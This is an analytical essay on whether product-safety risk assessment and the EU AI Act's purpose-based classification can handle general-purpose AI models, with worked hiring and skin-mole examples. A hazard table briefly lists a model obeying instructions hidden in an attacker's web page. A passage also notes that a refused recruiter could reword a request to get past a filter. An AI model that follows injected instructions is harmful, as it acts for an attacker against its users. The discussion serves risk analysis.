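# Whether general-purpose and foundation models fit traditional AI risk assessment frameworks

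## What risk assessment asks and what a general-purpose model is

Risk assessment means working out what harm a product or activity could cause, how likely and severe that harm would be, and whether people should accept the risk. Regulators and companies use versions of it for food, medicines, machinery and banks. It usually starts from what a thing is for and where people will use it. A general-purpose AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, has no single purpose or setting. The same model drafts contracts, debugs software and helps with chemistry homework, and its developer does not choose which. Lawmakers, standards bodies and researchers have had to decide whether they can adapt established methods to such models, or whether the level of scrutiny should depend on something other than use. The European Union's 2024 AI Act contains both approaches. One part sorts AI systems by purpose,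 and another applies to general-purpose models however people use them.

### The steps of a risk assessment

Much of the vocabulary of risk assessment comes from product safety. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for committees that write safety standards. It defines harm as injury or other damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on exposure to the hazard, how often a hazardous event happens, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm. A wet floor in a hospital corridor is a hazard, and a broken hip is a harm. The risk depends on how many patients walk there, how often one slips, and whether there is a handrail to grab.

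The AI Act's definition of risk, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, uses almost the same wording. Neither definition specifies how to combine the two quantities. Some assessors multiply them to get an expected loss, while others plot them on a grid and rank hazards by position.

The procedure that ISO/IEC recommend comes down to five steps:

1. Fix the context: who will use the product, whom else it affects, what it is for, and how people will predictably misuse it.
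2. Identify the hazards at each stage of the product's life, from installation to disposal.
3. Estimate the probability and severity of harm for the people exposed.
4. Compare the estimate with a criterion for tolerable risk.
5. If the risk is too high, treat it (reduce it), and go round again.

The first step includes misuse because suppliers cannot assume that customers will use a product as intended. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" covers any use the supplier did not intend but could readily predict from how people behave, such as standing on a chair to change a light bulb. In the last step, designers should first remove the hazard, then add guards, and only then rely on warnings, since guards fail and people ignore instructions.

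Step four differs from the others because measurement cannot settle it. ISO/IEC define tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, given the current values of society, and "safe" means only that no intolerable risk remains. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, argues that even the choice of which harms to count reflects whose interests a society thinks matter. Fry also doubts step three for some AI technologies, arguing that nobody can calculate the probability or the impact of a bad outcome and that "uncertainty" would be a more honest word than "risk". The objection about values applies to every risk assessment, while the objection about calculation is stronger for a new technology with a short accident record.

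### Processes and categories

Some risk frameworks prescribe a process and leave the conclusion to whoever carries it out. The best-known example is ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations of any type, in any industry. Its current edition, *Risk management* (2018), has the organisation set the scope, context and criteria, then identify, analyse and evaluate risks, then treat them, with monitoring and record-keeping throughout. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can be good or bad, so its notion of risk is wider than the one in product safety. In the 2009 edition, ISO singled out "establishing the context" as a key feature of the standard. ISO dropped that sentence from the current edition, but organisations still set the context before they begin any assessment.

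The American counterpart for AI is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, issued in 2023 and is now revising. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes it as voluntary and "use-case agnostic", with four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) instead of ISO's sequence. The framework sets no limit that a system must meet. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) does not prescribe how much risk is acceptable, and says that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable where organisations cannot decide how much risk to tolerate.

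Other frameworks, of which the AI Act is the leading example, sort products into categories in advance. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, the law has four levels of risk for AI systems. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and, from December 2026, apps that generate non-consensual intimate images. The next covers high-risk uses, such as scoring exams, deciding on loans and sorting CVs. Limited-risk systems have lighter transparency duties, and minimal-risk systems have none. A developer looks up the use (for high-risk systems, through Article 6 and Annex III) instead of calculating the risk from scratch.

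Legislators do this to save effort. According to Fry, risk-based regulation became popular in 1990s Britain in response to complaints of over-regulation, and it lets an agency with few staff concentrate on the worst dangers. Fry cites the regulation scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin on what any such regulator has to do: decide to whom or what the risk exists, decide what level is tolerable, assess the risks, put them into categories, and tie the categories to institutions and resources. Those tasks overlap heavily with the five steps above, but differ in who performs them and when. In a category framework, somebody has already assessed the risk for a whole class of products. ISO/IEC similarly let standards committees either assess known hazards themselves or leave manufacturers to assess the hazards they find.

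One kind of framework can also contain the other. The AI Act requires a company whose system falls into its high-risk category to run a continuous risk management process on it. Anyone can run such a process on any product if they can complete the first step, but categories are useful only if the product fits one of them.

### A program that ranks job applicants

Risk assessment works as designed on a purpose-built tool, such as a program that a company sells for ranking applicants to warehouse jobs. This example is hypothetical, and all its numbers are invented.

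The context is easy to write down. The buyers are logistics firms. The users are recruiters, who read only the applications at the top of the list. The people affected are the applicants, most of whom will never learn that the program exists. Its purpose is to rank applicants by how well they are likely to do in warehouse work. One foreseeable misuse is a buyer running it on existing staff to choose whom to dismiss.

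Next come the hazards. The company trained its program on past hiring decisions, and the recruiters who made those decisions liked unbroken work histories. So the program may push down people who took time out to raise children or recover from an illness. The harm is a lost interview, for a reason that has nothing to do with lifting boxes. (On a strict reading of the product-safety definition this is no harm at all, since nobody's health, property or environment has suffered. The AI Act's process for high-risk systems adds fundamental rights to health and safety, and NIST counts harm to individuals, groups and communities, which brings the lost interview in.)

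To estimate the risk, the company collects 200 old applications from people whom an experienced panel judged worth interviewing, half of them with a gap in their work history. The program scores 30 of the 100 applications with a gap below the cut-off, compared with 10 of the 100 without one, a difference of 20 percentage points. If the company's customers receive 1,000 qualified applications with gaps each year, about 200 people a year lose an interview because of the gap. The severity is moderate because each person can apply to other employers, but it would rise if every warehouse in the region bought the same program.

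The program fails because the company decided before the test to tolerate a difference of at most five points. The company then treats the risk in the usual order. Engineers first retrain the program without employment dates, and the numbers fall to 18 and 10. As a safeguard, recruiters must then reread applications just below the cut-off, which recovers half of the wrongly rejected people in each group and leaves 9 and 5. The difference is now four points, within the company's limit. Finally, the company writes instructions that restrict the program to warehouse hiring and rule out its use for dismissals. Some risk remains because the process still wrongly rejects nine in a hundred qualified people with employment gaps. The company keeps records to check whether results in real use match the test.

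The category framework also covers this case. The European Commission lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use, and the classification would be the same whether the difference was four points or forty. According to Fry, the system must then be assessed for conformity with the Act's requirements, entered in an EU database and covered by a signed declaration before it can go on the market. It is monitored afterwards and assessed again if it changes substantially.

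The assessment went smoothly because each later step could draw on the first. The company knew which applications to put in the test, how many people its program would affect, and what kind of unfairness its five-point limit covered. If the buyers were hospitals hiring surgeons, the company would have to redo nearly all of this work.

### From a training run to a product

Three terms for the newer kind of AI overlap and are easily confused. A foundation model is a model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many different tasks. The AI Act's term is general-purpose AI model, or GPAI model, which the European Commission's text defines as a model that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks however its provider puts it on the market, and can become part of many other products. The definition excludes models still in research or prototyping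 before they reach the market. A general-purpose AI system is a usable product that is built on a GPAI model and can itself serve a variety of purposes.

Most large language models are both foundation models and GPAI models, and *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) treats the two as one group. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose AI because scientists can adapt it to a variety of tasks. Its status under the AI Act is less clear. According to the law firm Freshfields, the European Commission's guidelines treat the ability to generate text or speech as a strong sign of generality, and AlphaFold 3 generates neither.

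The word "system" matters because the AI Act assigns risk levels to systems and has separate rules for the GPAI models inside them. Bengio and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. A system built on a general-purpose model need not be general-purpose itself, since a start-up could build the warehouse program on GPT-5 and sell it for that one purpose. AI agents take actions, such as browsing or running code, in pursuit of a goal. The European Commission explains that they are normally systems too, because they have some form of interface around a GPAI model.

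These products acquire a specific purpose late because of how companies make them. Developers first collect and clean enormous amounts of text, images or other data, much of it from the internet. They then pre-train the model on billions or trillions of examples, adjusting its internal connections (the "weights") whenever it makes mistakes. According to Bengio and colleagues, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Pre-training produces a base model, which has broad information but no particular purpose.

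Post-training refines the base model. One approach is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a narrower set of examples. For instance, a developer might train a general model on a large collection of radiological images to make it better at reading scans. In reinforcement learning, developers reward the outputs that people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, the answers that a checker can verify. They then combine the model with other components, such as a filter for harmful content or "scaffolding" software that lets the model plan and use tools. Finally, they deploy the system, collect feedback and keep updating it.

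Different companies may carry out different stages. One company can train a model and offer access through a programming interface, a second can turn it into a customer service chatbot, and a third can put that chatbot on its website. Under the AI Act, a provider places a model or system on the market, a downstream provider integrates a model into a system, and a deployer uses the system professionally. A company that alters another's model is usually called a "downstream modifier".

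This chain also makes it less clear what to assess. According to the trade news site PPC Land, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) date a model's life from the start of the large pre-training run and treat the provider's later changes as development of the same model. Yet Bengio and colleagues find that improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from inference compute, the computation a trained model uses when it answers or acts. A test of the base model can therefore miss abilities that users will find in the product.

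### The missing context

A risk assessment starts with the context of use, but the developer of a general-purpose model cannot list all the contexts. A recruiter who pastes fifty CVs into a chatbot and asks for a ranking, for example, has made a hiring tool without the developer knowing. NIST acknowledges that organisations developing an AI system often lack information about how people may use it, and that a company deploying a pre-trained model may not realise that its use carries risks the developer did not anticipate. Without a full list of contexts, the developer also cannot complete the list of hazards, define the group of people whose exposure needs estimating, or settle what risk is tolerable, which NIST calls "highly contextual". Barrett and colleagues still tell developers to identify the model's reasonably foreseeable uses, misuses and abuses, but warn that their guidance may not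 be enough for applications in particular sectors. For products that come without instructions, ISO/IEC fall back on generally understood patterns of usage. That helps with established uses such as drafting and coding, but much less with new ones.

Regulators and researchers have proposed four main alternatives to starting a risk assessment from a model's use. One is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, with legal duties applying above a set amount. Another is capability, or what the model can do, such as give substantial help to someone making a weapon. A third is reach, or how many people and businesses use the model, directly or through products built on it. These can be combined, and Bengio and colleagues note that risk thresholds for general-purpose AI draw on capabilities, impact, compute and reach, among other factors. The AI Act defines "systemic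 risk" as large-scale risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and its definition also mentions reach. The fourth proposal is entity-based regulation, which is based on the company that builds the model rather than the model itself, for instance on how much the company spends on research.

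## Classifying AI systems by intended purpose

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems start from intended purpose, the use for which a provider offers a system. Before a product goes on sale, its provider gathers what it has told customers about the product, checks whether the intended use appears in the Act's lists, and then looks for an exemption. This test gives a clear result for a program that ranks warehouse applicants, but the European Commission and the software industry disagree about the result for a general assistant such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot.

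Much of that disagreement concerns the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, issued on 19 May 2026. The guidelines run to well over a hundred pages, mostly examples. They are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. National regulators will probably start from them anyway, as the compliance vendor Secure Privacy expects.

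### Evidence of purpose

Article 3(12) of the Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends for the system, including the context and conditions of use. It lists the instructions for use, promotional and sales materials, the provider's statements, and the technical documentation as evidence of that purpose. A company therefore cannot describe a product as a study aid in the manual and sell it to schools as an exam grader. The European Commission adds that the provider must determine the intended purpose before the system goes on the market, whether or not anyone uses it yet.

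The warehouse program's intended purpose is clear from its brochure, which describes it as ranking applicants for warehouse jobs. If a buyer uses it to choose which existing staff to dismiss, that is reasonably foreseeable misuse, which by definition lies outside the intended purpose. Providers of high-risk systems must consider such misuse in their risk management, but it cannot make a system high-risk.

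Classifying systems by intended purpose lets companies work out their duties before they sell anything. But the provider, which has the most to lose from a high-risk label, also writes most of the evidence for the classification. As a safeguard, the Act allows market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products on sale, to re-examine a classification and fine a provider that chose the wrong one to avoid the rules.

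### Two routes to high-risk status

Under Article 6, a system can become high-risk in two ways. The first, based on existing product safety law, applies when the AI is a safety component of a product covered by the laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices, or is itself such a product. The product must also need a safety assessment by an outside body. AI in robot-assisted surgery is the Commission's standard example. A general assistant will rarely qualify this way. Even so, BSA, the trade association for business software companies, asked the Commission in its reply, *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), to confirm that a statement in the contract or product documentation is enough to keep a general-purpose system from being classified as high-risk this way.

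The other route is Annex III, which names eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A system can be high-risk under Annex III only if its use is on the closed list for one of these areas, which the European Commission can change only through a formal amendment. Similar uses can be treated differently. Software that watches students for cheating during an exam is on the education list, while software that checks their homework for plagiarism is not. According to the law firm DLA Piper's briefing *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), the draft counts mortgages as an essential service but not premium credit cards or loans for leisure.

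The employment list covers AI for recruiting or selecting people, in particular for placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. Under the European Commission's broad interpretation of "evaluate", a program that scores or shortlists applicants qualifies even if a recruiter makes the final choice, because human involvement does not change the system's purpose. If several modules share the work and their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, the provider has to classify them as one system. The same rule applies to AI agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

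### The exemption in Article 6(3)

A system on the Annex III list can still escape the high-risk rules if it satisfies any one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the year group applied for.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for instance by flagging contradictions in a completed report.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it. A check on whether a teacher's marks have drifted from the usual pattern is an example.
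- It performs a preparatory task, such as finding the legal provisions that a benefits official will need.

These conditions describe minor roles, and the European Commission wants them read narrowly. Software that files visa documents into fixed folders can be exempt, but not if it also labels them "useful" or "less useful", because the label is a judgement that may affect the outcome.

No system that profiles people can use the exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. The warehouse program does this, so it stays high-risk. Providers decide for themselves whether a system qualifies, but they must write down their reasons and register the system in an EU database.

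### A general assistant in a recruiter's hands

Suppose a company sells a general assistant by subscription and advertises it as "help with any task at work". A recruiter at a logistics firm pastes in fifty CVs and asks for the ten best. This is a typical case on the employment list, since the assistant is evaluating and ranking candidates. That remains true even if the recruiter makes the final decision, and the exemption is unavailable because ranking people by their CVs is profiling. The assistant's classification therefore depends on whether its provider intended this use.

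Article 3(12) does not settle whether an assistant offered for "any task at work" has a high-risk purpose. The phrase names no specific context, so one could argue that the assistant has no such purpose. But hiring is a task at work, so one could equally argue that the provider has offered the assistant for hiring. The definition was written for products with a description, and it has no rule for a description that covers every task.

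DLA Piper sets out another answer, that users decide how such tools are used and therefore define their intended purpose in the regulatory sense. This matches how people use chatbots, but it fits badly with the Act's definition, which refers to the provider. The Act does transfer the provider's duties to anyone who changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk. But that rule applies only to systems that were not already high-risk, so applying it requires first answering the question it is supposed to settle.

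The recruiter's other requests make matters worse. The European Commission gives about twenty examples of recruitment software, and each is a system with one job. None is a general assistant, although a general assistant could do much of what they do:

| Request | Treatment of a system built only for this |
|---|---|
| Write a job description from the recruiter's own list of tasks and skills | On the list, but exempt |
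| Decide which skills the job needs, then write the description | High-risk |
| Rank the applicants | High-risk |
| Schedule the interviews | On the list, but exempt |
| Flag discriminatory wording in the advertisement | Not on the list |
| Rework a CV for the applicant who wrote it | Not on the list |

A recruiter could make the first five requests in one morning while an applicant makes the last one to the same assistant. The Act classifies systems, not requests, so one label has to cover all six. For AI that evaluates people, the Commission's draft says this use counts even if it is only one of a system's several purposes. If that rule is applied strictly, a single high-risk purpose makes the whole assistant high-risk, including its scheduling functions.

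### How general models got their own chapter

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the law classified AI systems by use and had no separate rules for general models. GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, was then less than a year old, and few people outside the field had tried it. At the end of 2021, a draft circulated in the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, that would have made the gap explicit. Putting a general-purpose system on the market would not by itself have brought it under the law, and whoever gave the system a regulated purpose would have carried the duties.

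The Council had reversed itself by December 2022. Its agreed position applied the high-risk requirements, which the Commission was to adapt later, to any general-purpose system that customers might use for a high-risk purpose. Providers could avoid this by explicitly excluding all high-risk uses in their instructions. The exclusion had to be in good faith and did not count if the provider had sufficient reason to think people would misuse the system.

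ChatGPT appeared a week before the Council's vote. Unlike the Council, the European Parliament voted in June 2023 for rules that applied to foundation models themselves. Developers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, control the quality of their training data and document the model, regardless of how anyone later used it.

Those who wanted to leave general models out argued that a firm building a hiring tool knows exactly what it is building and can test it, while the developer of the underlying model does not know how it will be used. Making the developer meet hiring, lending and policing requirements in advance would, on this view, be expensive and mostly a waste. France, Germany and Italy made a version of this argument in a joint paper they circulated in November 2023, saying that the risk lies in the application and not in the technology. They wanted codes of conduct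 for foundation models instead of the Parliament's statutory duties.

Those who wanted the Act to cover general models also based their argument on what each party can know, but they focused on development. In April 2023, the AI Now Institute, an American research group, published a policy brief with dozens of signatories, *General Purpose AI Poses Serious Risks, Should Not Be Excluded From the EU's AI Act*. It argued that some harms originate in development, for example in the training data, where a customer can neither see nor repair them. It also warned that developers would use a standard legal disclaimer to shed their responsibility if the law allowed it.

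I find it hard to see either side as simply wrong here.

The two arguments concern different stages of development and use. Developers know what data the model was trained on, while customers know how it will be used. With a hiring tool built on a biased model, problems can arise at either stage.

The final Act, published in July 2024, kept the use-based categories for systems and added a separate chapter for GPAI models. The European Parliament's research service describes the result as regulating systems by the risks they pose and models by their capabilities, with further duties for the most capable models. The Act dropped the Council's rule on general-purpose systems but kept a definition of them and a few provisions that mention them. Article 75, for instance, sets out what national authorities should do if they suspect non-compliance in a general-purpose system that deployers can use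 directly for at least one high-risk purpose. Legislators evidently expected the high-risk rules to apply to some general assistants, but they did not specify which ones.

### Paragraph 12

The Commission's draft tries to fill that gap. Paragraph 12 covers providers whose materials present a system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" without consistently limiting its application or excluding high-risk uses. In that case the system's purpose "will be deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases", and the system is high-risk. The Commission says this applies in particular where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. Banning a use in the terms of service does not prevent this if the provider's examples or marketing promote that use. DLA Piper calls this, in effect, a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk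 purposes, and thinks it may set a high bar because many providers openly advertise their products for recruitment, legal research and public administration.

Suppose three companies sell the same assistant, built on the same model. Alder advertises it for any task and includes "shortlist these candidates" among its sample prompts, but forbids its use for hiring decisions in a clause deep in its terms of service. Birch also advertises it for any task and never mentions hiring. Cedar states on its website, in its manual and in its contracts that the assistant is not for recruitment, credit scoring, exam marking or any other use listed in Annex III, and nothing in its marketing suggests otherwise. Under paragraph 12, Alder's and Birch's assistants are high-risk and Cedar's is not, even though all three may rank a recruiter's candidates identically.

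BSA objects that paragraph 12, together with two related paragraphs, would "effectively eliminate the GPAI system category". A general-purpose system can by definition serve many purposes, so if breadth implies high-risk purposes, nearly every such system is high-risk. BSA wants usage policies and contract terms to count when a provider actively limits high-risk uses, and it wants examples of sufficient limits. It also argues that providers may be unable to control or even see what customers do with a general tool. In its view, a customer who uses such a tool for hiring has changed the tool's purpose and should be responsible for the result. Other business groups share the worry, and Borak (2026) reported similar complaints in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* when the consultation closed in July.

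In *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, written for a Portuguese technology cooperative, abeldantas rejects the industry's reading. A member of the AI Act Advisory Forum, a group of outside experts that advises the Commission, abeldantas calls it a straw man to say that paragraph 12 makes a system high-risk because it is capable of a high-risk task. On this view, the paragraph applies when the provider sells the system as able to do anything and does not genuinely limit it. Providers can comply with the high-risk rules or build a version that excludes those uses. They already train chatbots to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions, so abeldantas argues that they cannot claim to be unable to restrict their models.

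The reply is right on the narrow point. Cedar's assistant can draft, translate, summarise and write code, so it is still a general-purpose system, and it is not high-risk. The category shrinks, perhaps a great deal, but does not vanish. BSA's argument about customers is circular in the way described earlier. Using a general tool for hiring changes its purpose only if hiring was not already part of that purpose, which is the point in dispute.

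The comparison with bombs is weaker because a request for bomb-making instructions is usually recognisable from its content. Ranking fifty documents against a description is an ordinary task that people also do with grant proposals and rental listings, and a recruiter who was refused could remove the word "CV" and try again. A filter strict enough to catch this would probably block some harmless work too. Paragraph 12 covers what the provider's materials present and exclude, and it calls for limits that are clear, concrete and coherent "across all materials", so it does not clearly require a filter. Cedar might comply through careful drafting alone, in which case the rule would change what companies advertise more than what their assistants do. That could still matter, because an assistant that is not marketed to recruiters will presumably be used less for recruiting.

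Two passages in the draft are also in tension. In a footnote on recruitment, the European Commission says that a system for evaluating tenders is not high-risk merely because it is "theoretically capable" of evaluating a bid from a self-employed person. Yet paragraph 12 gives weight to uses that a system's capabilities make feasible. The passages are compatible if the difference lies in how the systems are presented, since the tender software has a narrow stated purpose and the general assistant does not. But this reading treats foreseeability oddly. Pasting CVs into Birch's assistant is a foreseeable use and makes the system high-risk, while pasting them into Cedar's is foreseeable misuse and does not, although the behaviour is identical and about equally easy to predict.

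Critics can also point to the drafting history. Paragraph 12 closely resembles the Council's 2022 rule, which covered general-purpose systems unless the provider excluded high-risk uses in good faith. The legislators dropped that rule, so non-binding guidance is an odd place to restore it. The Commission could answer that it is only interpreting "intended purpose", and that a company that markets a product for every use has little basis to object when a regulator treats high-risk uses as intended. A court might accept either argument. DLA Piper reads the draft as mostly confirming that whoever directs a high-risk use bears the burden, while adding a presumption against broadly marketed products. Under that reading, both the assistant's provider and the recruiter's employer could have duties.

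The May wording still appears to be current, as no final version seems to have come out by early December. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page describes the text as a draft that was open for comment until 23 July 2026, and Secure Privacy and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded give the end of 2026 as the target for adoption. Like industry, the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a civil society group, wants changes. It warned that several of the draft's examples could lead to inconsistent application, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*.

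### When the rules apply

The Commission has some time to decide, because the high-risk rules do not yet apply. They were due to apply to Annex III systems on 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products a year later. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Council gave the amendment final approval in June 2026, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported.

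One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the law, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament's research service, by October 2026 they had published only the standard on quality management and were still working on the rest.

Under the draft, the high-risk rules apply to a system on the market before 2 August 2026 only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. BSA wants the cut-off moved to December 2027 to match the new timetable. The exact date may matter less for general assistants than the meaning of "significantly", because their providers often replace the underlying models.

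Classification also affects customers. From 2 December 2027, certain deployers of Annex III systems must assess the systems' effect on fundamental rights before using them. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is taking comments on a template for this assessment until January 2027. An employer covered by this duty would need to know whether its general assistant is high-risk to tell whether it must complete the template.

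### The judgement behind the categories

None of these steps requires anyone to measure a risk. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) traces the Act's risk levels to an abstract assessment by the legislators and the Commission. It finds that the EU has presented no specific method for calculating risk, from the impact assessment of 2021 to the Commission's guidelines of 2025. The draft of May 2026 does not supply one for the exemption either. It says that there is no separate assessment of whether a system poses a significant risk beyond the four conditions in Article 6(3), so a provider could not exempt a hiring tool just by proving it almost harmless.

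A formula would be hard to write. Gasiola and colleagues show that each part of the Act's definition of risk (probability, severity and their combination) has several meanings. Probability, for example, depends on what counts as the event. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people have a billion conversations a year with a general assistant, and that one in a million ends in the unfair rejection of a qualified job applicant. The probability of harm in any one conversation is negligible, but 1,000 people a year lose a chance at a job.

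There is no common unit for measuring the severity of different harms. An EU court once ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a man whose data it had transferred unlawfully, but there is no agreed monetary value for free expression or the rule of law. In its impact assessment for the Act, the Commission said it could not quantify effects on fundamental rights, at least not in money.

The word "combination" is just as open. An assessor who multiplies probability by severity adds up the results for all possible harms:

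expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Here E stands for each possible harmful event, P(E) for its probability and s(E) for its severity. On an arbitrary scale, a disaster with a severity of 1,000,000 and a one-in-a-million probability scores 1, while a nuisance with a severity of 10 and an even chance scores 5. A regulator using this sum alone would deal with the nuisance first. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act instead puts severity first. It bans some practices however unlikely the harm, lists uses with severe effects in Annex III, and lets low probability count only afterwards, through the exemption. This is a plausible account of how the lists came about, but it fits less well with the Commission's view that the exemption depends on the kind of task a system performs, not on how often it does harm.

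Letting companies do the calculation also creates a danger of what the paper calls "risk hacking", or choosing whichever method gives the lowest answer. For example, a provider that estimates probability only from recorded harms has a reason to keep poor records, because if it records no harms, its estimate is zero. Fixed categories are harder to manipulate, which is a good reason to judge risk in the abstract. But the judgement about recruitment software concerned tools whose only purpose is to sort applicants. Paragraph 12 would extend it to assistants. Hiring may be a tiny share of an assistant's use, or the assistant may have so many users that it screens more applicants than any dedicated product. The Act would apply the same category in either case, without requiring anyone to find out first which is true.

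## Hazard analysis when uses and operating conditions are open-ended

A system's legal category determines which duties apply, but someone must still work out how the system could hurt people. Engineers had methods for this long before AI was regulated. They describe where and how a machine will operate, list its functions, ask how each could fail, and trace each failure to the harm it might cause. These methods suit an AI system with one job fairly well, but the developer of a general assistant cannot complete the first step because they cannot describe where it will operate.

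### From operating conditions to harm

Engineers who build self-driving vehicles use the term "operational design domain" for the stated conditions in which a system should work safely. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, gives the example of a vehicle that drives safely on a highway in clear weather. This does not show that the vehicle will drive safely on city streets or in a storm.

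Suppose a company sells a program that looks at photographs of moles and labels each one "harmless" or "suspicious". The company states that the program is for adult patients in a family doctor's surgery. A nurse takes the photograph with a lens the company supplies, and a doctor sees the label before deciding whether to refer the patient to a specialist.

In failure mode and effects analysis, the team goes through the program's functions one at a time and records how each could fail and what would follow:

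| Function | Failure | Trigger | Harm | Severity | Likelihood | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the photograph | Accepts a blurred one | Nurse in a hurry | Missed cancer | High | Occasional | Reject blurred images |
| Label the mole | Calls a cancer harmless | Dark skin, rare in the training photographs | Missed cancer | High | Probable | Add photographs and retest |
| Label the mole | Calls a harmless mole suspicious | Hair across the mole | Needless biopsy | Low | Probable | Doctor looks again |
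| File the result | Puts it in the wrong record | Two records open at once | Missed cancer | High | Remote | Nurse confirms the name |

The second row adapts an entry that Khlaaf wrote for a skin-cancer classifier. She rates the hazard "2B", the second-highest of four severity levels and the second-highest of five frequency levels. Death belongs in the top severity level, so another assessor could reasonably have rated a missed cancer higher.

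A fault tree runs in the opposite direction. The team starts from one bad outcome, here a patient with skin cancer who goes home without a referral, and works back to the combinations of events that could produce it. Suppose that, for a patient with cancer, there is a 2% chance that a blurred photograph leads to a "harmless" label and an 8% chance that the program misreads the mole for some other reason. Either event is enough, so if they are independent:

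P(wrong label) = 1 − (1 − 0.02)(1 − 0.08) ≈ 0.098

The doctor must also miss the cancer. If that happens in 30% of the mislabelled cases:

P(no referral) = 0.098 × 0.3 ≈ 0.03

About three in every hundred patients with skin cancer would go home. But the 30% has to come from doctors who have seen the program's label. A figure from doctors working alone could be badly wrong, because a doctor who has learned to trust the program may stop examining the skin closely.

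System-theoretic process analysis, which the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed, is a method for finding problems of this kind. Analysts draw a diagram of who controls what and what information each controller receives. For every action, such as a referral, they ask what would happen if it were missing, wrong, too early or too late. Harm can occur even when no part fails. For example, a program that stays within its specified error rate can still contribute to missed cancers if doctors trust its confident labels and skip their own examination.

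Khlaaf thinks failure mode analysis and fault trees suit AI badly when engineers use them alone. Both methods come from hardware engineering, where parts fail at random and manufacturers have measured how often. Software failures are systematic, because a design flaw persists until someone corrects it. Machine learning is harder still to analyse because "the design of an ML model determines only how it learns", so engineers cannot infer the model's behaviour from its design. The likelihood estimates for the mole program are therefore less certain than they would be for a pump, but the company at least knows which patients to photograph to test the program.

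### The same table for a general assistant

A developer of a general model can start the same exercise:

| Function | Failure | Trigger | Harm | Severity | Likelihood | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question | States a falsehood | Obscure topic | Depends on the use | — | — | Train it to admit doubt |
| Describe a photograph | Misreads it | Poor image | Depends on the use | — | — | Add a warning |
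| Write code | Leaves a security hole | Vague request | Depends on where the code runs | — | — | Scan the code |
| Read a web page | Obeys instructions hidden in it | Attacker's page | Depends on what the model can access | — | — | Filter the input |

The failures are easy to name, and testers can find many of the triggers, but the harm column is hard to fill in. If a patient photographs a mole, the failure in the second row means a missed cancer, with no nurse or doctor to catch it. If an art student photographs a painting, the same failure does almost no harm, so a single severity rating for both would be meaningless.

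The developer also leaves likelihood blank, for a slightly different reason. It can measure how often the model misreads photographs in a test set, but that gives the probability of a failure, not of a harm. To estimate the probability of harm, it would also need to know how many people send in photographs of moles and how many of them act on the answer. Usage records can supply part of this after release, but that is too late for an assessment before launch, and a developer that lets people download the model may have no such records.

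Open-ended use also makes controls less effective. A warning under every photograph would annoy the art student, and the patient would probably learn to ignore it. Even the list of functions includes only what the developer thought of, and people combine a model's abilities in ways nobody tried beforehand.

### Khlaaf's argument for stated domains

Khlaaf, writing for the security firm Trail of Bits, argues from gaps like these that nobody can properly evaluate the safety of a general model as such. She first distinguishes safety from alignment. AI developers often treat a system as safe when it does what people want, which they call alignment. Safety engineers ask instead whether the system harms anything around it. A system can meet its specification perfectly and still do harm, as when an assistant accurately translates a blackmail letter for a user and so helps harm the recipient.

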